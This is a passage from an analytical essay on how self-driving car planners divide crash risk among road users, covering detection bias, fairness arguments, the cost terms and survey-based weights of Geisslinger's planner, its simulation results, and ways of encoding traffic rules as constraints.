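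Crash statistics would also be slow to reveal the shift. If a fleet causes about 20 deaths a year, the count commonly varies by four or five through chance alone. If two such fleets each used a different position, the difference in cyclists' deaths would take about 19 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Counting injuries would be faster because they are more common, but inspecting the planner's calculations would be faster still.

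Goodall found a real design of this type in a 2014 Google patent. It describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car keeps further from the truck and so nearer to the small car, probably on the assumption that hitting the lighter vehicle would do less damage. Goodall expects that over millions of miles, drivers of small cars will have slightly more crashes than truck drivers as a result, though nobody has asked them whether they accept the added risk. He calls this probably legal but apparently unfair, and thinks the public might accept it if the manufacturer explained how the software divides risk and why.

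Regulators have acted before when a vehicle's design statistically raised the risk to some road users. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Union prohibited bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. They add that a planner is much harder to regulate than a bull bar.

### When a pattern becomes discrimination

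Liu calls such patterns structural discrimination, meaning a stable disadvantage for one group that builds up from many small decisions, even if nobody intended it. Liu argues that the trolley problem hides this discrimination because it concerns whether a single decision is justified, and many individually justified decisions can still have a terrible combined effect. Liu also describes two related forms, a bias toward passengers because passenger safety sells cars, and discrimination that comes from changes to streets that restrict where people can walk.

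Lin compares a crash rule to a military targeting algorithm because it systematically selects certain kinds of object to hit. Liu thinks the comparison goes too far, because targeting means acting freely and intentionally against a victim identified beforehand, whereas a crash rule operates under severe constraints and only makes some outcomes more likely. That difference matters when a court assigns blame, but it barely changes the risk to someone who drives a Volvo among cars programmed to hit Volvos rather than other cars.

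Liu doubts that the law would help. A manufacturer can defend each decision as the least harmful one available and deny any intent to disadvantage the group, and in constitutional cases American courts have treated even a clear difference in effect as insufficient proof of intent. Liu's view seems too pessimistic about law in general, because European Union law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. But helmeted motorcyclists and owners of small cars are not protected groups, so the best-known examples would probably fall outside that prohibition.

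To show where crash rules could lead, Liu imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes self-driving cars avoid whoever carries it. A manufacturer might issue a few to people of exceptional value to society. Others would want one too, but the device would protect nobody if everyone carried it, so the makers would have to introduce ranks. A car in an unavoidable crash would then hit the person with the lowest rank. Rich people already buy private security, but a bodyguard doesn't usually redirect danger to a passer-by, whereas the device would endanger someone else whenever it protected its carrier in a forced choice.

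### Burdens from sensors and data

A planner can also burden a group without any preference in its rule, because it can only protect people it detects. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, separates three technical causes:

- **Sensors.** Small objects are harder to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage.
- **Training data.** Detection software learns from labelled images and performs worse on kinds of people who seldom appear in them.
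- **Algorithms and their evaluation.** Engineers who tune a detector for average accuracy may miss a weakness that separate scores by skin tone or body size would reveal.

Tests have found such gaps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of labelled street images. The share of children missed was about 20% higher than the share of adults, and at night the detectors also performed differently for men and women. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines how a pedestrian is standing and which parts of the body are hidden. Both may contribute to the gap between children and adults, since a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. Moura, in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, raises a similar concern about disabled pedestrians.

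A 20% gap in missed detections shows which group the detector misses more often, but it doesn't mean that group will suffer 20% more injuries. The gap was measured in photographs, whereas a moving car gets many views of the same person and often has other sensors besides cameras.

A rule that weighs everyone equally can still shift risk onto people the detector is less sure about. Suppose a car passes midway between an adult and a child, with the same collision probability of 0.001 and the same harm value of 0.5 for each. The true risk to each is 0.0005. The detector is 95% confident that the adult is there and 70% confident about the child, and the planner multiplies each risk by that confidence. It calculates 0.000475 for the adult and 0.00035 for the child, so it moves toward the child. The cost function weighs both people equally, so an auditor who read only that function would find nothing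 wrong.

The remedy for unequal risk depends on its cause. Changing the weights in the cost function corrects a preference in the rule but doesn't protect a child the software never detected. Training the detector on more images of children may help with that, as may driving more slowly near schools. Engineers can separate the two causes by running the same planner twice in simulation, once with everyone's true position and once with the detector's output. Any inequality in the first run comes from the rule and the physics of crashes, and any additional inequality in the second comes from detection.

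Physics alone explains much of the inequality in who bears the risk. Compared with a selfish version, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner shifted risk from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car, and it reduced their risk by more than it raised the car's. Vulnerable road users still bore the higher risk because a crash does them more harm. An unequal result therefore doesn't prove that the rule is biased. Hölzer uses "discrimination" only for wrongful unequal treatment, such as when engineers neglected a foreseeable risk, and leaves policymakers to decide how much of the remaining inequality to accept.

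### Does everyone gain in advance?

The main defence of harm minimisation is that everyone can expect to benefit from it. Nobody knows in advance who will be in which accident, so a rule that lowers total deaths lowers each person's own chance of death, which gives each person a selfish reason to accept it. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use game theory to argue similarly that a single compulsory setting for all cars would be in everybody's interest.

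The argument works when people actually change places. In the lane example, moving toward the cyclist adds three deaths per billion passes on the bicycle and removes four in the car. Someone who is in each position equally often is safer overall. Someone who makes more than 4/3 as many passes on the bicycle as in the car is at greater risk overall, and a person who only cycles is at greater risk on every pass. Children and people who cannot afford a car are mostly in that position, and they can know before any crash that the rule is bad for them.

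The helmet case fails the same test. Averaged over all 2,000 riders, the chance of death in a forced choice falls from 25% to 20%. A rider who didn't know whether he would be wearing a helmet should welcome that. But riders do know, and the risk doubles for those who always wear one.

A defender can reply that people should choose as if they didn't know their own position. The philosopher John Rawls proposed such a "veil of ignorance" for choosing the rules of a society. But the defender is then claiming only that the rule is impartial between people, and no longer that each actual person gains from it. Ignorance also doesn't lead to harm minimisation by itself, because the choice depends on how much people would gamble. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average welfare, which is the utilitarian answer.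 Leben also starts from a veil, but concludes that people would protect whoever is worst off.

Another reply compares self-driving cars with human drivers. Suppose human drivers face the 1,000 forced choices and hit riders at random, killing 200 with helmets. Self-driving cars are safer and face only 300 such choices, but they always hit the helmeted rider, killing 120. Helmeted riders are still better off than they were among human drivers. With these numbers, everyone gains as long as automation more than halves the number of forced choices. But the same cars could have chosen at random and killed only 60 helmeted riders, so helmeted riders can welcome the cars and still object to the rule.

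Official standards can blur this distinction. The German ethics commission of 2017 requires automated driving to reduce harm overall compared with human drivers, but total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. Hölzer warns that a system with fewer crashes might have moved danger from passengers to vulnerable road users. The commission also rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, but Geisslinger and colleagues report an exception for reducing the number of victims when the forecast is probabilistic and the victims are not yet identified. It is unclear whether the helmet rule falls under this exception, because the engineers writing the software don't know the victims' names but do know whether they will be wearing helmets.

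Goodall recommends a set of questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that cover what a total of the risks leaves out. They include how much the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had any say in it, and whether the person deciding profits from other people's exposure. The driver of the small car beside the truck gets no benefit from the self-driving car's lane position and had no say in it, while the self-driving car's passengers and manufacturer both benefit.

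### Bystanders and people who create the risk

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that harm minimisation and the argument from ignorance both wrongly ignore the difference between people who are involved in an impending crash and people who are not. Someone in the path of a skidding car is already in danger, while a person on the pavement is in danger only if the car swerves there. Hübner and White justify the distinction by arguing that the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped, or alternatively by appealing to differences between the claims people can make. They would keep harm minimisation but add constraints that protect the uninvolved.

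The engineer Chris Gerdes has a similar intuition. In Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), he asks why a car should avoid a bicycle by swerving into another car that was obeying the law. He finds this hard to justify even if it might do less harm. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches the stricter conclusion that in a dilemma, a car should not swerve away from the person in its path if that puts other people at risk. He thinks this holds even if it is right to divert the trolley.

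This changes the helmet case. In the version that Zócalo Public Square describes, the car can also hit the truck ahead and injure its own owner. That makes both motorcyclists bystanders. A constraint that protects bystanders rules out hitting either one, so the car does not need to compare their helmets.

As a policy for a whole fleet, a ban on swerving into bystanders rewards caution, unlike the helmet rule, because people can reduce their risk by staying out of the road. Its drawback is that the car will sometimes hit five people in its path to spare one on the pavement. The burden also still falls on a recognisable group, those who have to use the road without a vehicle around them. Cyclists, for example, often have no pavement to retreat to. Streetsblog USA proposes building protected cycle lanes that cars cannot enter, which would remove the choice between hitting the cyclist and hitting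 the oncoming car.

Involvement is also hard to define when no crash is imminent. If a car shifts 20 centimetres toward a cyclist, there is no accident yet to involve the cyclist in, and everyone nearby already faces some risk. The line between involved and uninvolved people is clear in emergencies but much less clear in choices of lane position, where most of the statistical risk arises.

Kauppinen (2020) argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people who voluntarily do something that foreseeably creates risk, when they had reasonable alternatives, become liable to bear more of the harm. He thinks choosing to travel in a self-driving car usually creates some of this liability, so the car should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to its users. Lin makes a similar suggestion about drivers who introduce a risk to pedestrians and cyclists.

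Accounting for responsibility would also increase the risk assigned to some pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues think it reasonable to assign more risk to someone who crosses against a red light. They leave responsibility out of their formula because they know of no way to measure each person's share. Instead, they suggest assigning less risk to vulnerable road users in general, since pedestrians create less danger than cars do. Their caution seems right, because a car that detects someone in the crossing during a red light may be unable to determine whether he ignored the signal or started on green and walks slowly. If it assigned him more risk, old and disabled people would repeatedly bear the burden.

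Utilitarian rules don't take fault into account. Goodall describes a self-driving car waiting at a crossing while a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The car could escape into the next lane, but the driver might then hit a pedestrian. A utilitarian car stays and absorbs the impact, even if the collision leaves its passenger paralysed, because the pedestrian would otherwise die. Goodall thinks most people would find that unacceptable. But fault doesn't settle the matter, because the distracted driver is at fault and the car's choice is mainly about how to divide the danger between its passenger and the pedestrian, neither of whom caused it.

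### Utilitarian replies

A utilitarian can compare whole crash policies by all their consequences, including how people respond, instead of judging each crash separately. If enough riders would give up their helmets to avoid being targeted, the policy with the lowest total harm is one that ignores helmets, and he can adopt it without any principle of fairness. He can account for responsibility in the same way. If cars always sacrificed their passengers for pedestrians who ran into the road, more pedestrians might do it, so a policy that gives careless people less protection could save lives even if nobody deserves to be hurt.

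He can also point the critics to the table's figures for unhelmeted riders. Compared with harm minimisation, the coin toss saves 200 helmeted riders but kills 300 more unhelmeted ones. Unhelmeted riders are a recognisable group too, and it is not obvious that they should die for going without a helmet. Anyone who prefers the coin toss has to explain why dividing the danger evenly justifies 100 additional deaths.

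Another option is to keep the crash rule and correct its effects by other means. A helmet law would remove the incentive to ride bareheaded, and a levy on self-driving cars could pay for cycle lanes or compensate the groups that carry extra risk. Compensation works reasonably well for injuries and higher insurance premiums, but it can't help people who are killed. It also requires identifying the groups that carry extra risk, which may take decades of crash records.

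Once a utilitarian counts incentives, his answer depends on facts that could easily have been different. In the larger example, the rule against helmeted riders fails if 5% of them give up their helmets but succeeds if 4% do. At 4%, a utilitarian who counts only deaths can't object to the rule, even though it still kills far more helmeted riders than a coin toss would. To object, he would have to give some weight to how the harm is distributed, as well as to the total.

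## Adding fairness terms and a limit on risk

A cost function can account for how harm is distributed by including terms that rise when risk falls unevenly or when someone could be hurt especially badly. A planner can also reject any trajectory that puts too much risk on one person. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in its final form in 2023 adds three fairness terms to the average risk and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

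### How the planner chooses

The planner starts with a route along the centre of the lanes, which ignores other road users. It generates trajectories around this route by combining several final sideways positions with several final speeds, and connects each combination to the car's present state with a smooth curve. Each trajectory covers two seconds. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation that develops the planner further, Geisslinger (2024) reports that longer plans took more computing time without working significantly better. For every trajectory, the planner calculates the risk to each road user.

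Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level holds trajectories that the car physically cannot follow. The second holds those that lead to a collision, the third those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest those that are valid. The planner calculates costs only for the trajectories in the highest level that contains any, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It starts the process again a tenth of a second later.

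### A limit on risk

If $U$ is the set of trajectories and $R_{\max}$ the maximum acceptable risk, the planner chooses from

$$U_V = \begin{cases} \{u \in U \mid R_u \le R_{\max}\} & \text{if at least one trajectory meets the limit} \\ U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For other road users, the risk $R_u$ comes from a collision with the car. The car itself might hit any of several road users, so the planner combines those risks and treats the collisions as independent:

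$$R_{\text{car}} = 1 - \prod_{i}(1 - R_i)$$

Three possible collisions with a risk of 0.0002 each give a combined risk of just under 0.0006. A trajectory can therefore exceed a limit of 0.0005 even though each collision's risk is below it.

In the earlier overtaking example, passing close exposed the cyclist to a risk of 0.001, while moving over the centre line exposed the car's occupant and the oncoming driver to a risk of 0.0003 each. A limit of 0.0005 per person rules out passing close. A limit of 0.0002 rules out both manoeuvres, so the car waits behind the cyclist, however high the penalty for delay. With the cost function alone, a high enough penalty would make it overtake.

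When no trajectory meets the limit, the planner ignores mobility and comfort and chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk term. The limit is therefore not a hard constraint, but the car always has a trajectory to follow.

Geisslinger and colleagues value the risk limit partly because it makes explicit how much risk a society accepts in exchange for mobility. This is a political choice that societies already make implicitly when they set speed limits. The researchers suggest using the safety of human drivers as a first guide to setting the risk limit, but they expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

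The limit applies to each two-second plan separately, so a small number is less strict than it looks. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods. If a car stayed exactly at a limit of $10^{-5}$ for one person after another, it would cause a serious injury about every 56 hours, or about every 5,600 hours at a limit of $10^{-7}$. Real cars would be far below the limit most of the time, but a regulator who wants to cap yearly injuries would need a separate limit.

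### Equality, the worst-off and responsibility

The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users. With $n$ road users there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$J_E(u) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i(u) - R_j(u)|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The car calculates a separate risk to itself from every other road user, but only one risk for each of them, from a collision with the car. If it added up its own risks before comparing them, it would always appear to be in the most danger, and the equality term would shift risk onto everyone else. Geisslinger instead keeps the car's risks separate and compares them one by one with the other road users' risks.

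The worst-off term considers only the greatest harm that anyone might suffer:

$$J_M(u) = \left[\max_i H_i(u)\right]^{\gamma}, \quad \gamma \ge 1$$

This term follows the maximin principle, which prefers the option with the best worst outcome. The formula contains no probability, so its values would normally be far larger than those of the other terms. The exponent $\gamma$ shrinks these values, since a number between 0 and 1 becomes smaller when raised to a higher power.

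The responsibility term reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger. Each road user gets a share of responsibility $r_i$, from 0 up to but not including 1:

$$J_R(u) = \sum_i r_i(u)\,R_i(u)$$

In 2021 the group left responsibility out because it had no way to measure it. The later planner estimates it from a "reachable set," the area a road user can get to at each moment without breaking traffic rules or the laws of physics. A cyclist is not responsible for a possible collision inside their reachable set, but must have broken a traffic rule to be in a physically possible collision outside it. Motor vehicles also receive a small share of responsibility however they are driven, because their mass and speed create most of the danger on the road.

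The method is limited by what the car can detect. Geisslinger describes a driver who sensibly swerves to avoid a vehicle that the self-driving car has not detected. The planner would assign him responsibility anyway. It also cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. Nobody has set the values of $r_i$ for particular violations, though Geisslinger thinks forgetting to signal should count for less than running a red light.

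The preprint multiplies the average-risk, equality and worst-off terms by weights ($w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$), adds them up, and subtracts the responsibility term multiplied by $w_B$. This subtracts too much, because the planner divides the average risk by $n$ but not the responsibility term. With five road users, anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 would have a negative weight, and the planner would count danger to that person as a benefit. The dissertation corrects this by dividing both by $n$:

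$$J_{\text{risk}}(u) = w_B\left[J_B(u) - \frac{J_R(u)}{n}\right] + w_E J_E(u) + w_M J_M(u)$$

The part in brackets equals $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i$, so the risk to a person with a responsibility of 0.5 counts half as much as the risk to an innocent one. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a risk of 0.001 to a pedestrian who ran into the road, or swerve, with a risk of 0.0006 to its passenger. The average-risk term favours swerving. If the pedestrian's responsibility is 0.5, his risk counts as 0.0005 and the car stays in its lane, although swerving would cause less expected harm.

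### When equality makes everyone worse off

Suppose option C gives three people a risk of 0.0005 each, and option D gives them 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004.

| | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Option C | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Option D | 0.000233 | 0.0002 |

All three people are safer under D. But if the planner uses only the average and equality terms, it picks C when

$$0.0005\,w_B < 0.000233\,w_B + 0.0002\,w_E$$

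which is true once $w_E$ is more than about 1.33 times $w_B$. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Geisslinger gives a more extreme example, in which equality alone prefers that two people certainly suffer the greatest possible harm, rather than that one of them faces a 10% chance of slight harm and the other none.

The problem can arise at lower weights too. If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the average risk rises by $\varepsilon/n$. That person belongs to $n-1$ of the pairs, and the difference in each shrinks by $\varepsilon$, so the average difference falls by $2\varepsilon/n$. The total cost therefore falls whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, which includes the case of equal weights. Below that ratio, these two terms never give a lower combined cost to an option that is worse for everyone.

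Responsibility lowers the threshold further. If the safest person has a share of responsibility $r$, increasing his risk improves the planner's score once $w_E$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}(1-r)w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility term so that the car would never increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. The average and responsibility terms together meet this goal, but adding the equality term can defeat it.

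A simple safeguard would be to discard any trajectory that is worse for someone than another available trajectory and better for nobody, in risk or in travel time, before applying the cost function. An egalitarian could accept this, because people usually want equal risks out of concern for those who bear more, and raising everyone else's risk to match does not help them.

### Protecting the worst-off

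Leben's algorithm gives absolute priority to the worst-off person by maximising that person's chance of survival. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Leben argues that self-interested people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would all agree to this rule.

Keeling rejected Leben's rule in 2018, mainly because it gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose a car threatens ten people. If it goes straight, one of them has a 50% chance of survival and the other nine have a 99% chance. If it swerves, all ten have a 51% chance. Leben's rule makes the car swerve, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.59 to 4.9. The rule seems wrong here even to someone who refuses to add up harms across people, because each of the nine loses 48 percentage points in their chance of survival so that one person can gain one point.

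Measuring only survival also ignores nonfatal injuries. An action that leaves someone paralysed scores the same as one that leaves him unhurt, if he is equally likely to live. Geisslinger concludes that an ethical assessment has to include both the probability of a collision and the severity of the harm.

The planner's worst-off term measures severity but leaves out probability, so it can favor a much riskier trajectory. Suppose one trajectory has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash with a harm value of 0.9, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash with a harm value of 0.8. The second is almost 9,000 times as risky, but with $\gamma = 10$ it gets the better worst-off score, 0.11 compared with 0.35 for the first. That difference of 0.24 outweighs the difference in risk, which is less than 0.01, unless the worst-off term has a very small weight. Leben's rule would choose the first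 trajectory, because everyone's chance of survival is higher.

This could matter in ordinary traffic, because the prediction software spreads its probabilities over a bell-shaped curve that never reaches zero. Geisslinger notes that it assigns a small probability even to collisions that could not happen. If every conceivable crash counts, the worst one may be with a truck that has almost no chance of hitting the car. A better term might use the highest risk, $\max_i R_i$, instead of the highest harm. This would still favour whoever is in most danger and would rank D above C.

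### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations. The fair version weighted the average, equality and worst-off terms equally, the selfish version minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard version ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, the group compared the 100 highest risks for each type of road user. The standard version produced the highest risks for everyone. The fair version put the car at about the same risk as the selfish version did, but it put people outside the car, especially vulnerable road users, at considerably less risk.

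The benefit was smaller in the crashes that occurred in the simulation. People outside the car, including vulnerable road users, suffered similar harm under the fair and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

The dissertation repeated the test with weights from a survey: 0.53 for the average, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. It also tested each term alone. The table adds up the harm values of all crashes and lists vulnerable road users separately from other people outside the car.

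| Planner | Self-driving car | Vulnerable road users | Others outside the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

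With these weights, the fair planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish planner did. Harm to the self-driving car rose by only 0.51, while harm to other people outside it, mostly in vehicles, rose by 1.07, though Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the self-driving car.

Nearly all of the improvement for cyclists and pedestrians came from the average-risk term, which made the planner take their risk into account. By itself, this term lowered harm to vulnerable road users from 3.41 to 1.58. Adding the other two terms lowered it by a further 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. Each unit corresponds to roughly one expected serious injury, so differences this small over 2,000 scenarios could easily be due to chance.

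The planner with only the equality term protected vulnerable road users best. Compared with the average-risk planner, it reduced harm to them by 0.69 units but increased harm to the car by more than 5. The planner with only the worst-off term did worse than the selfish planner for every group, including vulnerable road users.

These tests have several limits. Other road users followed a script and did not react to the car, so a vehicle behind might drive into it at low speed instead of braking. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility term. The car could hit walls and road edges while the scripted vehicles could not, which inflates its share of the harm. Many scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. The 100 highest risks also don't show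 the car's average risk, which in the dissertation was about 50% higher under the fair planner than under the selfish one.

### What a limit changes

None of these runs used the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger tested it separately, first on a single scene where the car follows a slow scooter along a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of $10^{-7}$, it stays behind, although no rule about overtaking or safe distances requires it to. If the plan covers only one second instead of two, the car may begin to overtake before it can detect the danger.

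Geisslinger then added limits of different strictness to the fair planner and ran the 2,000 scenarios again.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 14.13 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 13.32 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 12.00 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12.73 |

Here, limiting each person's risk mainly improved safety rather than fairness. The best limit reduced total harm by 21%, far more than the difference between the average-risk planner and the fair one, but it barely changed how the harm was divided between groups.

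Part of this effect may come from the planner's fallback rather than from the limit itself. When every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and minimises risk alone, and this happens more often as the limit gets stricter. An engineer could get some of the same benefit by reducing the weight on mobility throughout.

Harm rose again at the strictest limit. Geisslinger attributes this to the scripted traffic, in which a car that slows or stops can cause a crash because the cars behind it do not react. On a real road, a very strict limit would more likely leave the car waiting at junctions. The simulation cannot identify the best limit because it omits or distorts the two main drawbacks of a strict one, delay and the reactions of other drivers.

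### Who may set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the limit open and called for a social consensus on them. They used equal weights only as an example. Equal weights are not neutral, because the effect of a weight depends on the size of the term it multiplies, and engineers set the size of the worst-off term when they choose $\gamma$.

The survey was an attempt to let the public decide the weights. It asked nine questions, each about two people and two options, without mentioning cars. In one example, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both. The gap between the two people's risks is 0.4 larger in option A, while the worst possible harm is 0.4 larger in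 option B. Someone who picks A therefore puts more weight on protecting the worst-off than on equality. The nine answers together narrow down a person's three weights.

After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, 247 participants remained. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to average risk, 34.7% to the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. The three terms could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the terms capture much of how people think about such choices. The results also count against Leben's claim about the veil of ignorance, because participants judged as outsiders with no position of their own and most did not give the worst-off absolute priority.

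These numbers are a poor basis for programming a car. Four in five participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. They also disagreed widely, so the mean may describe a view that few of them hold. Geisslinger calls the mean a compromise rather than a consensus, and proposes asking people which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer.

A weight of 0.35 on the worst-off also means something different in a planner than it did in the survey. The survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, and harm values without an exponent. In traffic, probabilities are often thousands of times smaller, and the planner raises the worst harm to the power $\gamma$. With the survey's weights, equality has less than half the weight of average risk, so those two terms cannot favour making everyone worse off. They can still favour raising the safest person's risk if that person's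 responsibility is above about 0.55, and nobody asked the participants about responsibility.

Even a perfect survey might not be enough. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argue in a 2025 book, which Hölzer reviews, that the public has to decide these questions, but that a view is not right merely because most people hold it. They want policymakers to weigh public opinion together with moral theory. By that standard, averaging 247 answers is insufficient because it doesn't explain why the result would be fair. In the dissertation, Geisslinger defends the planner as a first proposal that should improve on existing software, not as a complete moral theory. That defence is reasonable for a research prototype, but weaker for a fleet that exposes people to risk without asking them.

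Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair neglect engineering, although they themselves insist that regulation must "talk to code." A law that requires "fair" risk would leave the programmer to choose among the three terms. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) proposes another decision model for dangerous situations and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

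Passengers could also choose for themselves. The legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with higher insurance premiums toward the egoist end. An elderly couple could choose to sacrifice themselves in a dilemma, while a father could refuse. But the setting also determines the risk to cyclists and pedestrians, who cannot choose it, and the higher premium does not make them safer.

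The law so far excludes some settings without choosing among the rest. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany's 2021 act with leading the world in regulating self-driving cars, but describes its treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". European Union rules from August 2022, as Geisslinger summarises them, forbid cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to prioritise protecting people inside a fully automated vehicle over people outside it. These rules appear to exclude the selfish planner but would permit the average-risk planner, the equality planner and any mixture of the two, although in the simulations their total harm differed by more than a third. Unless regulators go further, manufacturers will choose the weights, and their customers have a reason to prefer cars that protect passengers first.

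## Writing duties and prohibitions as constraints

Anyone who thinks a car must never do certain things, whatever the gain elsewhere, needs to write those prohibitions as constraints rather than as more weights, and precisely enough for software to check. Engineers can write a lane boundary as a constraint in one line of code. A traffic rule takes much more work, and for some moral duties it is unclear what the software should measure.

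### Constraints in a vehicle controller

Engineers at Stanford University have built rules of this kind into the software that steers a car, for example in Thornton, Pan and colleagues' *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the reasoning. They start from optimal control, a method first developed for rockets, in which a controller looks for the commands that minimise a cost. For a car that should follow a path smoothly, the cost might be

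$$J = C_1\sum_{i} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the car's distance from the intended path at moment $i$, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. The weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine how far the car will stray from its path to keep the steering gentle.

Gerdes and Thornton restrict the search to paths on which the car hits nobody, rather than adding collisions to this sum. If such a path exists, the car takes one, however abrupt the steering. Weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel would hide the fact that the collision simply matters more. Weights of such different sizes can also disrupt the calculation and make the car steer erratically.

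They simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder on the right and an obstacle blocking its lane. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, which lengthened the blockage for everyone behind it. When the boundaries were softer, the car went around the obstacle, either through the opposite lane if nobody was coming or along the shoulder. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, ran similar experiments with a real vehicle and a double yellow line. According to New Atlas, a car that is penalized for how far it crosses a softened line may cross as little as possible and squeeze past the obstacle, which Thornton called "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat."

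To soften a constraint, engineers add a slack variable $s$, which measures how far the car breaks the rule. For the rule about leaving a cyclist 1.5 metres, the planner would solve

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u) + W s \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(u) \ge 1.5 - s,\quad s \ge 0$$

where $d(u)$ is the smallest gap on trajectory $u$ and $W$ is the price of each metre of violation. Suppose that moving closer to the cyclist would reduce the other costs by 3 per metre. If $W$ is 10, breaking the rule never pays, so the car leaves the full 1.5 metres whenever it can. If no trajectory leaves that much, the car still has an answer, and it breaks the rule as little as its other costs allow. If $W$ is 2, breaking the rule does pay, and the duty has become a preference.

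The same thing can happen less visibly when engineers square the slack, as they often do to make the problem easier to solve. With $W = 10$, the car then minimises $10s^2 - 3s$, which is lowest at $s = 0.15$. It passes the cyclist at 1.35 metres even though it had room for 1.5. Someone who read only that the planner had a "soft constraint" of 1.5 metres would not know this.

Gerdes and Thornton assigned the highest costs to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and these costs also rank the rules when they conflict. They were less sure how to treat traffic laws. Human drivers treat these laws more like costs, although they seem like natural constraints. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit a little, and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Google had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer. Gerdes and Thornton therefore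 suggested using constraints for collisions and costs for traffic laws.

Gerdes has since become stricter. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that a self-driving car should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision, and that it must still meet its duty of care to others when it does. This makes the traffic code a constraint again, with one exception. But a car stuck behind a double-parked van has no collision to avoid, so it would have to wait unless the traffic code allows drivers to cross the line around an obstruction.

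### One traffic rule in logic

German law requires drivers to keep far enough from the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Software needs that distance as a number. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the basis of many national traffic codes, does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

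Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, supply the missing definitions for German motorways. They gather the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, then restate each rule in exact but ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. Only then do they translate it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true at which times. In slightly simplified form, their rule is

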